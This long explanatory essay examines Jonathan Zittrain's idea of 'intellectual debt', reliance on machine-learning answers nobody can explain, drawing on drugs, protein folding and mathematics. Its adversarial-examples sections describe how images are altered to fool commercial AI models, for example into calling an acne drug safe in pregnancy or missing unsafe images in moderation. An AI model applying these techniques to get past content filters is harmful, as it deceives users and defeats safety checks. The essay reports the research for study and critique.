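# Zittrain's intellectual debt: relying on machine learning answers that nobody can explain

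## What intellectual debt means

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, introduced the term "intellectual debt" in July 2019 for what people take on when they use an answer that works without knowing why it works. He meant it mainly as a warning about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. But people relied on such answers long before computers, and he explained the idea using drugs as an example.

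In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain begins his case with a sentence from the "Mechanism of Action" section of the leaflet for modafinil (brand name Provigil), a drug that keeps people awake: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Such gaps are common because drug companies have long worked by trial and error. They test new substances on cells or mice and take the ones that help and do no obvious harm into human trials. Regulators approve those that pass, and nobody has to explain why they work. A drug's success sometimes prompts research that finds the mechanism, but some mechanisms stay unknown for good. Zittrain calls this approach "answers first, explanations later". He fears that machine learning is spreading it from medicine to almost every field in which people want predictions.

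Zittrain published the idea in several versions. The New Yorker ran a short one, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, on 23 July 2019. He had drawn it from a longer essay, *Intellectual Debt*, which appeared on Medium the next day. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research institute that he co-founded, promoted the longer essay. In January 2020 he gave the Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Clare Hall, Cambridge, and spent the second on what is wrong "when machine learning gets it right". Three people replied: Stephen Cave, who ran a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, the astronomer Martin Rees and the historian of science Sophia Roosth. The university put a two-hour recording of their replies online. The longer essay became a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, and the University of Utah Press published the lecture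 in 2024, in volume 39 of the printed Tanner Lectures.

### How a model learns

Suppose some engineers want a system that can tell cats from everything else. They collect many thousands of pictures and label each one as cat or not cat. A computer represents each picture as a long list of numbers that give the colour and brightness of every point. The model is a formula with a huge number of adjustable settings, or weights, which start out more or less random. A training program feeds a picture into the formula, gets back a guess and measures how far it is from the label. For each weight, the program then calculates whether a slight increase would make that error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After enough rounds the guesses are good, which the engineers confirm with labelled pictures that they kept out of the training. This check is a form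 of validation, which shows that the system works but doesn't explain how.

The procedure never requires a cause. It adjusts the weights to reduce error, and it can use any regularity that goes along with the label, whether that is a cat's whiskers or the kind of sofa cats lie on. This is why Zittrain calls such systems "statistical correlation engines". One of his medical examples is a model that predicts whether a patient with pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, will live another year. It predicts this better than the best physicians but does not identify what is killing the patient. Zittrain acknowledges that some researchers build models that do offer explanations, but in 2019 he considered these rare. The language models behind today's chatbots start from the same procedure, but they learn to predict the next word of a text instead of a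 label.

### Technical debt, and what Zittrain adds

Zittrain took the debt metaphor from software engineering. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced it in 1992, in a report on a financial program his team had written. He argued that shipping first-draft code is like borrowing money. The product gets out sooner, and no harm follows if the programmers soon rewrite the code. If they don't, the time they later lose to its flaws is the interest. "Technical debt" is now the usual name for the future cost of maintaining software built or changed in haste.

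Zittrain's main example is the Royal Bank of Scotland. In the summer of 2012 the bank applied a routine patch to its transaction software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money, make payments or see their balances. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. The bank took days to find the fault, reconstruct the corrupted data and rerun the transactions in the right order. Zittrain attributes the failure to technical debt. Banks computerised early and have since built websites, phone apps and links to other banks on top of programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. Few people can now predict what a small change to such a system will do.

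Machine learning makes this worse, as a group of Google engineers argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). A team can build a useful model quickly and then face "massive ongoing maintenance costs". Some of the reasons apply to ordinary software too, but others are specific to machine learning. A model blends its inputs, so changing one alters how much all the others count, and nobody can improve one part in isolation. Other teams may become "undeclared consumers", using the model's output without telling its owners, and their systems break when the owners change something. A model can also influence its own future training data, as when a shopping site trains its model on clicks on products that the model selected for display.

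In each of these cases, somebody is responsible for the debt. RBS ran the software and had to fix the problems it caused. A bank can also find out how much it would cost to stop using its old programs, and Zittrain mentions consultants who charged hundreds of millions of dollars for this. And somebody once understood the COBOL, even if that person has retired.

Zittrain stresses that society as a whole takes on intellectual debt, and that the debt can build up in the gaps between systems that have different owners and were never formally connected. Often, then, nobody keeps track of it. His remedy is a balance sheet, a public record of where unexplained answers are in use and how much depends on them. He also writes that a machine learning model has no magician who knows the secret behind the trick, so there is no retired expert to call for an explanation.

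### Three kinds of not knowing

That last point is true of an image classifier, but it is less obviously the problem with a drug. The difference matters because Zittrain's definition depends on not knowing "why" an answer works, and his examples involve more than one kind of ignorance.

Aspirin, Zittrain's favourite example after modafinil, was for a long time a case of missing theory, because nobody knew why it worked. Chemists knew its structure and could make as much of it as they liked, but they didn't know what it did inside the body. They would have had the same gap in their knowledge if a computer or a folk healer had suggested the drug.

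Inception, the Google image classifier that Zittrain discusses at length, is a case of model opacity, which means that nobody can explain how the model gets from its input to its output. Even the Google engineers who built it cannot say how it gets a given photograph right. But no theory of the world is missing, or at least none that anyone needs, because people know what a cat looks like. Before Google had Inception, it sorted its images with the help of an online game in which volunteers guessed what others would see in a picture, and any player could have explained that they recognized a cat by its ears and whiskers.

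Zittrain moves between the two without saying so. He blames Inception's weaknesses on the lack of a "theory of cathood", which makes an opaque model sound like an unexplained drug. Yet either condition can occur without the other. He himself cites an almost perfect match between the divorce rate in Maine and the amount of margarine that Americans eat. A one-line formula that predicted divorces from margarine would be transparent, but nobody could say why it held, presumably because the match is due to chance. In the case of the model for lung patients, doctors cannot follow the calculation and may also not know what about certain hearts foretells death. If they could follow the calculation, they would learn where to look, but they would still have to do the medical research.

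An explanation can also be unlearned, meaning that it exists but the people relying on the result have not learned it. Zittrain comes near this sense when he compares the use of AI in health care to cribbing the answers to a test instead of learning the material, which the teacher knows. The sense has become important in software, where programmers now accept large amounts of code from AI systems and writers have named several related debts. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) uses that name for the gap between what a program does and what its maintainers can currently explain. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which surveys practitioners' writing on the subject, quotes one of them on "approving diffs you haven't fully read", a diff being a list of changes to the code. It also reports that engineers sometimes blame messy code when the real trouble is that they no longer understand it. Generated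 code is a loose fit for unlearned explanation, since it may be that no human ever held the explanation. Still, a competent programmer with enough time could work it out from the code, whereas nobody in 1900 could have worked out how aspirin works by examining a tablet.

### When aspirin was paid off

Even for aspirin, it is hard to say when the debt ended. Zittrain dates the discovery to 1897 and the explanation to 1995, citing an article in the University of Chicago's newspaper for the second date, and concludes that an explanation can take a century. But in 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1982 for his work on prostaglandins. In 1975 Gerald Roth, Nancy Stanford and Philip Majerus found that aspirin does this by attaching a small chemical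 group to the enzyme that makes them. In 1995 Michael Garavito's laboratory in Chicago reported the enzyme's structure with that group in place, which showed how the group blocks the way into the enzyme.

So the debt lasted 74 or 98 years, depending on what counts as an explanation. Zittrain wrote in The New Yorker that no one had "convincingly" explained aspirin before 1995, and the later date depends on the word "convincingly". For most practical purposes 1971 seems the better date, because Vane's finding already explained why aspirin also upsets the stomach, whose lining prostaglandins help to protect.

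The later findings did not end the surprises either. Merck used this research to design the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which was meant to spare the stomach by acting on only one form of the enzyme. The company withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. Modafinil is also only partly understood. Pharmacologists know that it slows the removal of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but they have not settled how much of the drug's wakefulness effect this explains. Such debts seem to shrink in stages rather than all at once, with each stage answering some questions and leaving others.

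### How far the metaphor goes

Zittrain freely uses the vocabulary of loans, such as principal, interest and default, but he doesn't say what each term stands for in intellectual debt, so readers have to work it out themselves.

The principal of an intellectual debt is presumably the missing explanation, or the work of finding it. For software, *Epistemological Debt* offers something closer to a quantity, the share of a system's behaviour for which no maintainer has an up-to-date theory.

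It is harder to say what counts as interest on this debt. The best candidate in Zittrain's texts is the extra testing that ignorance makes necessary. If doctors understood how two drugs work, they could often predict that the drugs will clash. If they don't, somebody has to test the combination, or patients discover the problem after the drugs are on the market. Zittrain writes that the number of tests must grow exponentially with the number of unexplained drugs. That is an overstatement if only pairs matter, because n drugs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten drugs need 45 tests and a hundred need 4,950, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs. The growth is exponential if combinations of every size matter. Ten drugs allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow more than a million. Either way, there are soon more combinations than anyone can test,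 so his point still holds.

This growth, however, comes from the number of unexplained things in use together. Unlike interest on money, it does not build up with time alone. Aspirin did not become more dangerous with each year it went unexplained, and after decades of use doctors knew far more about its effects than they had at the start. People let the debt "compound", in Zittrain's word, by relying on the answer for more and more.

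Default happens when somebody needs the explanation and doesn't have it. *Epistemological Debt* says this occurs when something fails and no one available can do the reasoning needed to repair it. Zittrain similarly expects intellectual debt to come due as errors and vulnerabilities.

The debt metaphor is weakest where it implies a lender. Nobody lent the knowledge, nobody can demand repayment, and there is no agreed amount. There may not even be anything to repay. Zittrain cites the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that some natural phenomena can be predicted with enough computing power but have no underlying theory to discover. If that is true of a given phenomenon, people who use the prediction have not put off the work of explaining it, so it is odd to call them debtors.

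*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) raises a related objection to talk of technical debt in machine learning, which is that it implies "a clean, debt-free state is achievable". The objection applies more strongly to Zittrain, who writes of plumbing ideas to "bedrock truth", because explanations tend to stop before they reach it. One of his own examples of a proper theory is Newton's account of gravity. Newton declined to say what causes gravity, but engineers have still used his account to send spacecraft to the planets. A sensible version of Zittrain's idea has to depend on whether people understand an answer well enough for the use they are making of it, and that standard will be far higher for a cancer diagnosis than for a film recommendation.

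Zittrain would probably accept this, because he does not want a world without intellectual debt. He writes in The New Yorker that it can be "indispensable", and that treatments nobody fundamentally understands have saved millions of lives. For more than twenty years, surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, and no one can say how the treatment works. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. If an AI system comes up with a good pizza recipe, he recommends eating the pizza. He also thinks the debt can help research, because an answer that works can show researchers where a theory is worth looking for.

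Zittrain worries about intellectual debt that nobody tracks. Unexplained systems may fail in ways no one foresees, they may interact with one another, and their success may draw money and talent away from the search for explanations. Relying on an unexplained answer can be reasonable in a single case. But he argues that without a record of such cases, nobody can tell, in advance or afterwards, whether a given amount of debt is worth taking on.

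## Whether unexplained systems fail in hidden ways

Two of Zittrain's three worries are about failures nobody foresees, either in a single system or among several that interact.

Zittrain's argument about single systems starts from the premise that people who don't know how a system works cannot predict how it will behave in unusual situations. Training on more varied data makes fewer situations unusual, but an attacker can still construct an input that would never turn up by itself. Meanwhile the system is right day after day, so its users build it into larger systems, forget that it is there and dismiss the people who used to do its job and could have checked its answers. Zittrain compares these users to a chicken that trusts the farmer because the farmer has always fed it. He cites experiments to show that systems do fail on unusual inputs, but he offers little beyond the chicken comparison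 to show that users become complacent.

### Cats, turtles and skin lesions

The experiments used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model misjudge them, often in ways people cannot see. In 2017 and 2018, MIT students attacked Google's image classifier. They changed the pixels of a cat photo so slightly that it looked the same, but the classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also 3D-printed a turtle and painted it so that it still looked like a turtle to people, but the classifier labeled it a rifle from every angle. In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues showed that similar attacks could make medical software reverse its correct judgments of whether a skin lesion was malignant. Zittrain points out that someone might have a motive for such an attack, because insurers pay for some diagnoses and not for others.

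In the simplest form of the attack, an attacker with a copy of the model calculates which small change to each pixel would make the wrong answer more likely. This reverses training, which adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. No single change is visible, but a photo has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up.

Zittrain argues that a system that looked for whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least make only the mistakes that people make. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas, one of the students behind the guacamole cat, and several colleagues gave a more exact diagnosis. They altered pictures so that a model classified a dog, say, as a cat, and relabelled each picture with the model's wrong answer. Then they trained a new model on these pictures, nearly all of which would look mislabelled to a person. The new model still did far better than chance on ordinary photos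 with correct labels, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photos.

On this account, the classifier had learned a real pattern in photographs of cats, not a coincidence like the one between margarine and divorce. People cannot see the pattern, and an attacker can easily fake it. Testing the classifier on additional ordinary photos would not expose the weakness, because the pattern holds in those photos too.

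### How current models fare

Today's chatbots can describe a photo in detail, which Inception could not, but they are still easy to fool. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial models whose inner workings they could not see. They altered a picture until several freely available image models represented it much like a different picture, then showed it to the commercial models. The basic technique dates from 2016. In one test with 90 altered photos of ten celebrities, four widely used models failed to recognize the person in 84% to 96% of the photos. Getting a model to name a particular wrong person worked less often, in 22% to 54% of cases.

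They also altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models they tested answered every time that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy. Pictures with prominent text, such as a medicine box, needed larger alterations, presumably because the models can read the text.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a newer method against ten leading commercial models. On average, 77.1% of their altered pictures led a model to describe something close to the scene the attackers had chosen. When the researchers halved the limit on how much each pixel could change, success against six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably defend against the attack, and it raised the success rate against GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%. In a test of content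 moderation, GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe pictures before the researchers altered them, and 9.1% afterwards. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary web versions of three chatbots mistaking a panda for a dog.

Zhang and colleagues concede that such attacks did little harm outside the laboratory for most of their history, and that real attackers can often get the same result more simply, for instance with a sticker. They think the risk has grown because people now ask chatbots whether a news photo is genuine and tend to believe the reply.

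Zittrain was right that high accuracy can hide a serious weakness, and years of better models have not removed it. An explanation might not remove it either. Researchers now understand a good deal about why adversarial examples work, but they still have no dependable way to stop them.

### Whether validation is enough

The strongest objection to Zittrain comes from medicine, and its two best-known advocates both published before he did. *Vijay Pande reads his essay on why we shouldn’t fear AI*, which first ran in The New York Times in 2018, argues that doctors are black boxes too. Pande, then a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that a doctor can name a few of the signs that led to a diagnosis, but not all the training, half-remembered cases and hunches behind it. He considered AI more transparent because engineers can audit a model and probe it in ways that nobody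 can probe a brain.

This is a good answer to anyone who would hold software to a standard that no doctor meets. But Pande still expects researchers to find explanations, so he is predicting that the intellectual debt will be temporary. His comparison also doesn't address how the mistakes differ. Doctors misread scans in ways that other doctors recognize, and no doctor would reverse a diagnosis because of an invisible change to the image.

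Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that testing can matter more than explanation. He thinks medicine's theories are often less reliable than its trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, although nobody is sure why. London argues that if tests show an opaque system diagnoses a disease more accurately than the alternatives, doctors who prefer a simpler, less accurate one are putting patients at risk for the sake of an explanation that may be wrong.

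But a trial covers only the conditions it tested, and one of London's own examples shows how easily those conditions can change. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was correct because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could go home, it would have taken away the care that made these patients low-risk. Checking the model against past records could not have revealed this problem, because all the patients in the records had received the usual care.

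London draws a different lesson from the case, which is that a system validated for one decision should not be used to make another. He wants regulators to approve each system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific illness. He also wants developers to test each system on data from several settings and run trials against standard care, and somebody to keep checking its accuracy after it is in use.

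This version of validation is far more demanding than a single accuracy score, and it answers most of the reply. It would have kept the pneumonia model out of admissions decisions, provided that somebody noticed the change of purpose. It works less well against attackers. A trial's result holds for patients similar to those it sampled, but an attacker looks for inputs that the sample missed. Drug testers can ignore this problem because no attacker chooses who takes the drug, but the makers of a content filter or a system that approves insurance claims have to account for it.

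### When systems affect one another

Zittrain argues that unexplained systems won't stay isolated, because other systems will use the data they produce. He asks readers to imagine the New York subway synchronised with the trains at Grand Central and with "smart" traffic lights across the city.

Zittrain again compares these systems to drugs, whose combinations soon become too numerous to test. Twenty drugs make only 190 pairs, but 1,048,555 combinations of two or more (2²⁰ − 20 − 1). Neither count is a good guide for software. Most programs never exchange data, so most combinations are irrelevant, but two programs that do can interact in many ways, depending on which acts first and how often. Testers would first have to find out which programs are connected, and often nobody has a list.

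Zittrain's best example involves only two very simple programs. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. Used copies started at $35.54, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, but the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen watched the prices rise for ten days and worked out the rules behind them. Each day the cheaper seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then set its price at 1.27059 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

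Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. Ten rounds multiply a price by nearly 10.8, which turns $2.2 million into $23.7 million. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and stepped in, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). If bordeebook had started near the price of a used copy, it would have needed about 46 rounds to reach the price that Eisen first saw. At one round a day, both sellers could have overlooked the increases for more than six weeks.

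Each rule is simple and makes sense by itself, but together they make prices rise without limit if the product of their two multipliers exceeds 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup above about 0.17% would have had this effect, but bordeebook could not work that out without knowing profnath's rule.

Zittrain assumes that neither seller used machine learning, and he infers that thousands of interacting models will be much harder to predict. That seems likely, but the example also counts against part of his case. If both sellers had used opaque models and researchers had then explained each one completely, the sellers would still have ended up where they actually did, with two rules that anyone could understand and a price of $23 million.

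Something similar happened on a much larger scale in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when, by Zittrain's account, automated trading wiped more than $1 trillion off the main American share indices for 36 minutes. American regulators put much of the blame on one investment fund's selling program, which also followed a plain rule. It sold futures contracts at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth with each other. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

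### Lawrence's disagreement

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge who previously led a team at Amazon, thinks the debt lies mainly in such interactions. In *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer*, a talk he gave a month after Zittrain's Tanner Lectures, Lawrence (2020) adopted the term but disputed where the lasting problem is. He argued that engineers already have good tools for dealing with a single model. They can change one input and see how the answer changes, check the model regularly against new data, and retrain it when its accuracy slips. If they neglect this, he would rather call the result technical debt, because they have skipped maintenance.

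Lawrence thinks the lasting debt comes from how companies build large software. They divide a big task among small teams, typically of four to ten people, and each team looks after one component, or service. This makes the work manageable, but nobody is responsible for understanding the whole system. Often one veteran engineer comes close to understanding it, and colleagues learn to ask that person before they change anything. Lawrence calls this engineer Lancelot, and says that Lancelot eventually becomes overloaded and loses track as well.

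Meanwhile, other teams start to use a service for purposes its developers never considered. Even if the developers were careful, a model that was fair and explainable in its original use may be neither in the new one. Lawrence's course notes, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, repeat the argument and give the example of a driverless car that relies partly on its road detector to detect cyclists. When engineers improve the road detector, the car gets worse at detecting cyclists because the cyclist detector had adapted to the old version's quirks.

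Lawrence's account fits the Amazon book and the flash crash better than Zittrain's does. It also fits the pneumonia model, which would have become dangerous only if used for a new purpose. But Lawrence is too confident about single models. Regular checks and retraining will catch an outdated model, but they have not stopped adversarial examples. He acknowledges that engineers usually judge models by average performance and that models often handle exceptional cases "extremely badly".

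He also supplies some of the support that Zittrain's point about complacency lacks. He says a model has a "sell-by date" because the population it describes keeps changing, but teams often don't set up any way to track its decline because they are under pressure to launch. This is an insider's testimony rather than a measurement, but it describes the same habit of installing a model and forgetting it.

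Lawrence proposes a remedy he calls data-oriented architecture. In the usual design, each service hides its data behind an interface, so engineers have to search the code to find out what a decision depended on. Lawrence wants every service to declare its inputs and outputs in a shared system. A program can then trace which data affected which decision, even when no engineer knows, and the company can add tests when somebody puts a service to a new use. His team at Amazon built a programming language called Milan for this purpose.

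His Cambridge colleague Christian Cabrera Jojoa applies the idea to AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions on their own) in the 2026 slides *Mitigating Intellectual Debt in AI Systems*. Each agent writes its actions to a shared record, which can show what data an action used and who is responsible for it. In a small test where agents explored a grid, the records alone were enough to work out which agent had discovered what and which moves were wasted.

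A grid is very different from a bank, and a record of where data went does not explain why a model turned it into a particular answer. The record would still help with the driverless car, by showing engineers that the cyclist detector depends on the part they are about to replace. It would not have helped the two booksellers, who were competitors, shared no software beyond Amazon's website and had no reason to publish their pricing rules. Data-oriented architecture works inside an organisation that adopts it, but does not cover interactions between separately owned systems, where Zittrain says intellectual debt can also build up.

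### Models that fail together

Systems can also fail together without exchanging any data, if they have learned the same mistakes. If employers all choose the same hiring model because it is the best available, they will all misjudge the same applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than several less accurate but independent judges would.

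Several 2026 studies measure how much models' errors overlap. In one, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten copies of a model bet on the answers to forecasting questions. Their errors were so similar that the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

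Copies of one model should be expected to agree, so it is more important to compare models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Part of this correlation comes from how the study measures error, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered every question with roughly 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common, because both errors would depend almost entirely on the same outcomes. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline for how often independent models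 would agree, and that researchers have to choose that baseline.

Other evidence is harder to dismiss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict for each pair, and warns that counting suppliers can exaggerate how diverse a group of models is. Adversarial examples are stronger evidence, because people have no difficulty with the pictures, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain the shared mistake. Nie and colleagues show a single altered picture that misled six commercial models, though they made it without using any of them.

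A user who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore learn less than they would expect from two different brands. A reverse image search may not help either. When Zhang and colleagues searched Google, Yandex and Bing with an altered photo of the serial killer Ted Bundy, all three returned generic results.

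## Whether people stop looking for explanations

Zittrain's third worry, which he calls the "most profound", is that good answers will draw people away from the search for theory. He points out that few companies would build a particle accelerator but any company can take up machine learning, and that firms like Google and Facebook hold more of the data needed for useful predictions than a university does. A company may be content with an answer that works. If it also keeps the answer to itself, the academics who would most like to supply the theory won't know there is anything to explain. Anyone who wondered how aspirin worked could buy some and study it, but outsiders can't study a model that a company never mentions. Meanwhile, governments shift research money towards practical results, which gives academics a reason to produce unexplained answers themselves.

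Zittrain adds that intellectual debt shifts control, as financial debt does. A loan gives the lender some power over the borrower, and earlier agreements limit later choices. His first example is the driverless car. When an ordinary car's brakes fail, the driver decides whom to put at risk, but the designers of a driverless car can make that decision years in advance. However, the designers' power comes from automating the decision, and they would have it even if they wrote a rule that everyone could read.

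Zittrain's other example fits better. He imagines home insurance prices that change by the minute as a model predicts new risks, and people who rely on their own AI systems for advice such as staying home today or wearing blue to a job interview. A homeowner who knows why a premium rose can mend the roof or dispute the reasoning, but one who doesn't know can only pay or ask another machine. The company that runs the model is close to being a lender, which the debt metaphor otherwise lacks.

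### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Zittrain's evidence that research was already changing came mainly from work on predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers who try to predict shapes by computer compare their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have not yet released. In 2018 about ten researchers from DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, entered for the first time. Their program, AlphaFold, beat academic groups that had worked on the problem for decades.

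Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered his own model in the contest, wrote afterwards in the essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that academics feared industrial labs would do the best research from then on, "with mere breadcrumbs left for academic groups". Zittrain cites the essay and an interview in which AlQuraishi complained that his field gave the most prestige to papers that collect large data sets, and far less to papers with new concepts.

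The essay supports Zittrain less than this suggests. AlQuraishi considered the advance plainly good for science, and he put much of the blame for the defeat on academics. Rival groups hid their methods from each other between contests, and he thought two of them together had known enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. He was harsher about the drug companies, which had spent almost nothing on a problem central to their business. His remarks about prestige described an old habit of his field, which AlphaFold can't have caused.

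AlphaFold's method is a better example of answers without theory. The program compared a protein with related proteins. When two amino acids in the chain have tended to mutate together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape. AlphaFold used such patterns to estimate the distance between each pair, then adjusted the chain until its shape fitted the estimates. It built a new energy formula for each protein, mostly from data on related proteins, whereas earlier researchers had looked for one formula that would hold for any protein. AlphaFold could find the final shape without representing how a real chain folds into it.

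AlphaFold2 predicted protein shapes with close to laboratory accuracy in 2020, and two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) explains that predicting the shape is only one part of the folding problem. The other parts are to work out which forces favour that shape and how the protein chain reaches it so quickly, and AlphaFold has not come close to solving either. Balasco and her colleagues gave the program versions of a small, well-studied protein with up to eight mutations at once. It still predicted something like the normal shape, although any one of these mutations could completely destabilise the protein in laboratory experiments.

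Longhi, Ventura and colleagues (2025) write in *When artificial intelligence meets protein research* that a theory of folding based on physics is "still missing". It was missing before AlphaFold too, so the program did not create this intellectual debt. Zittrain claims that success will discourage people from looking for an explanation.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026), provides the best evidence on what researchers did next. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures almost overnight. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures laboratories had already found, but a great deal for the rest, which made up 92% of the roughly 570,000 well-catalogued proteins in the sample. Basic research on proteins without a laboratory structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to those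 that had one. Laboratories kept solving structures at almost the same rate as before, often using a prediction as their starting point. Early drug research showed no similar shift towards the proteins whose structures had been newly predicted.

So the answers did not end curiosity about proteins. But the relative rise may partly reflect attention that moved from one group of proteins to the other, and Hill and Stein note that established scientists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. The papers they counted are also mostly about what proteins do, while Zittrain asks whether people still try to find out why proteins fold.

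Some researchers still look for explanations of how proteins fold, and AlphaFold helps them. *FoldPAthreader*, a program from 2024, searches AlphaFold's database for distant relatives of a protein and uses them to predict the steps by which the protein folds. Other researchers study the prediction programs themselves. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that three such programs first process chemical properties such as electric charge and later work out distances. This finding is about the programs and may not apply to proteins in nature.

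Zittrain's prediction about companies held up better. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" the biologist Debora Marks asked in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, wasn't surprised either, although he listed several problems that remain open, such as how proteins change shape as they work.

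In 2018, by AlQuraishi's account, DeepMind had no plans to release its code. But it later put more than 200 million predictions online for free and gave academics the weights of AlphaFold3, so outside groups have been able to continue the work. The decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google, where it brought in little revenue, and another company might well decide differently.

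A newer case from biology is too recent to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In early October nobody knew what the new system does, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Such a delay is not unusual, since biologists noticed the DNA repeats that mark CRISPR in 1987 and did not demonstrate their function until 2007. People were also still working on the subject themselves. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, said that Anthropic had made "essentially the same finding" as a team there, which had not yet published.

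### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a different test of the claim, because a proof contains the reasoning as well as the answer. A program such as Lean can check every step, and after that nobody has grounds to doubt the result. But people who can confirm that each line follows from the one before may still have no idea why the statement is true or where else the method would work.

In two cases from October 2026, people quickly caught up with an AI's result. The first concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each with three parts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and computer scientists had based many other results on it. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, along with a proof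 checked by the proof-checking program Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

The second case involved the problems of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all the points of a network. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed could not grow appreciably more slowly than the square of the list's length for the first problem, or the cube of the number of points for the second. An internal Anthropic model proved both assumptions wrong. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The gain is tiny in practice, so most of the result's value lies in understanding how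 it is possible.

People who can shorten a proof usually know what each step was for, so the shorter proofs are a good sign that people understood the originals, unless an AI also did the shortening. They came far sooner than the explanation of how aspirin works, but a proof already has its reasoning written out. Both problems were also famous, so many capable people wanted to read the proofs.

Most AI results will not get so many readers. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. About 45% of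 the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For the other 400 or so, somebody has to read the argument or translate it into such code to find out whether it is right.

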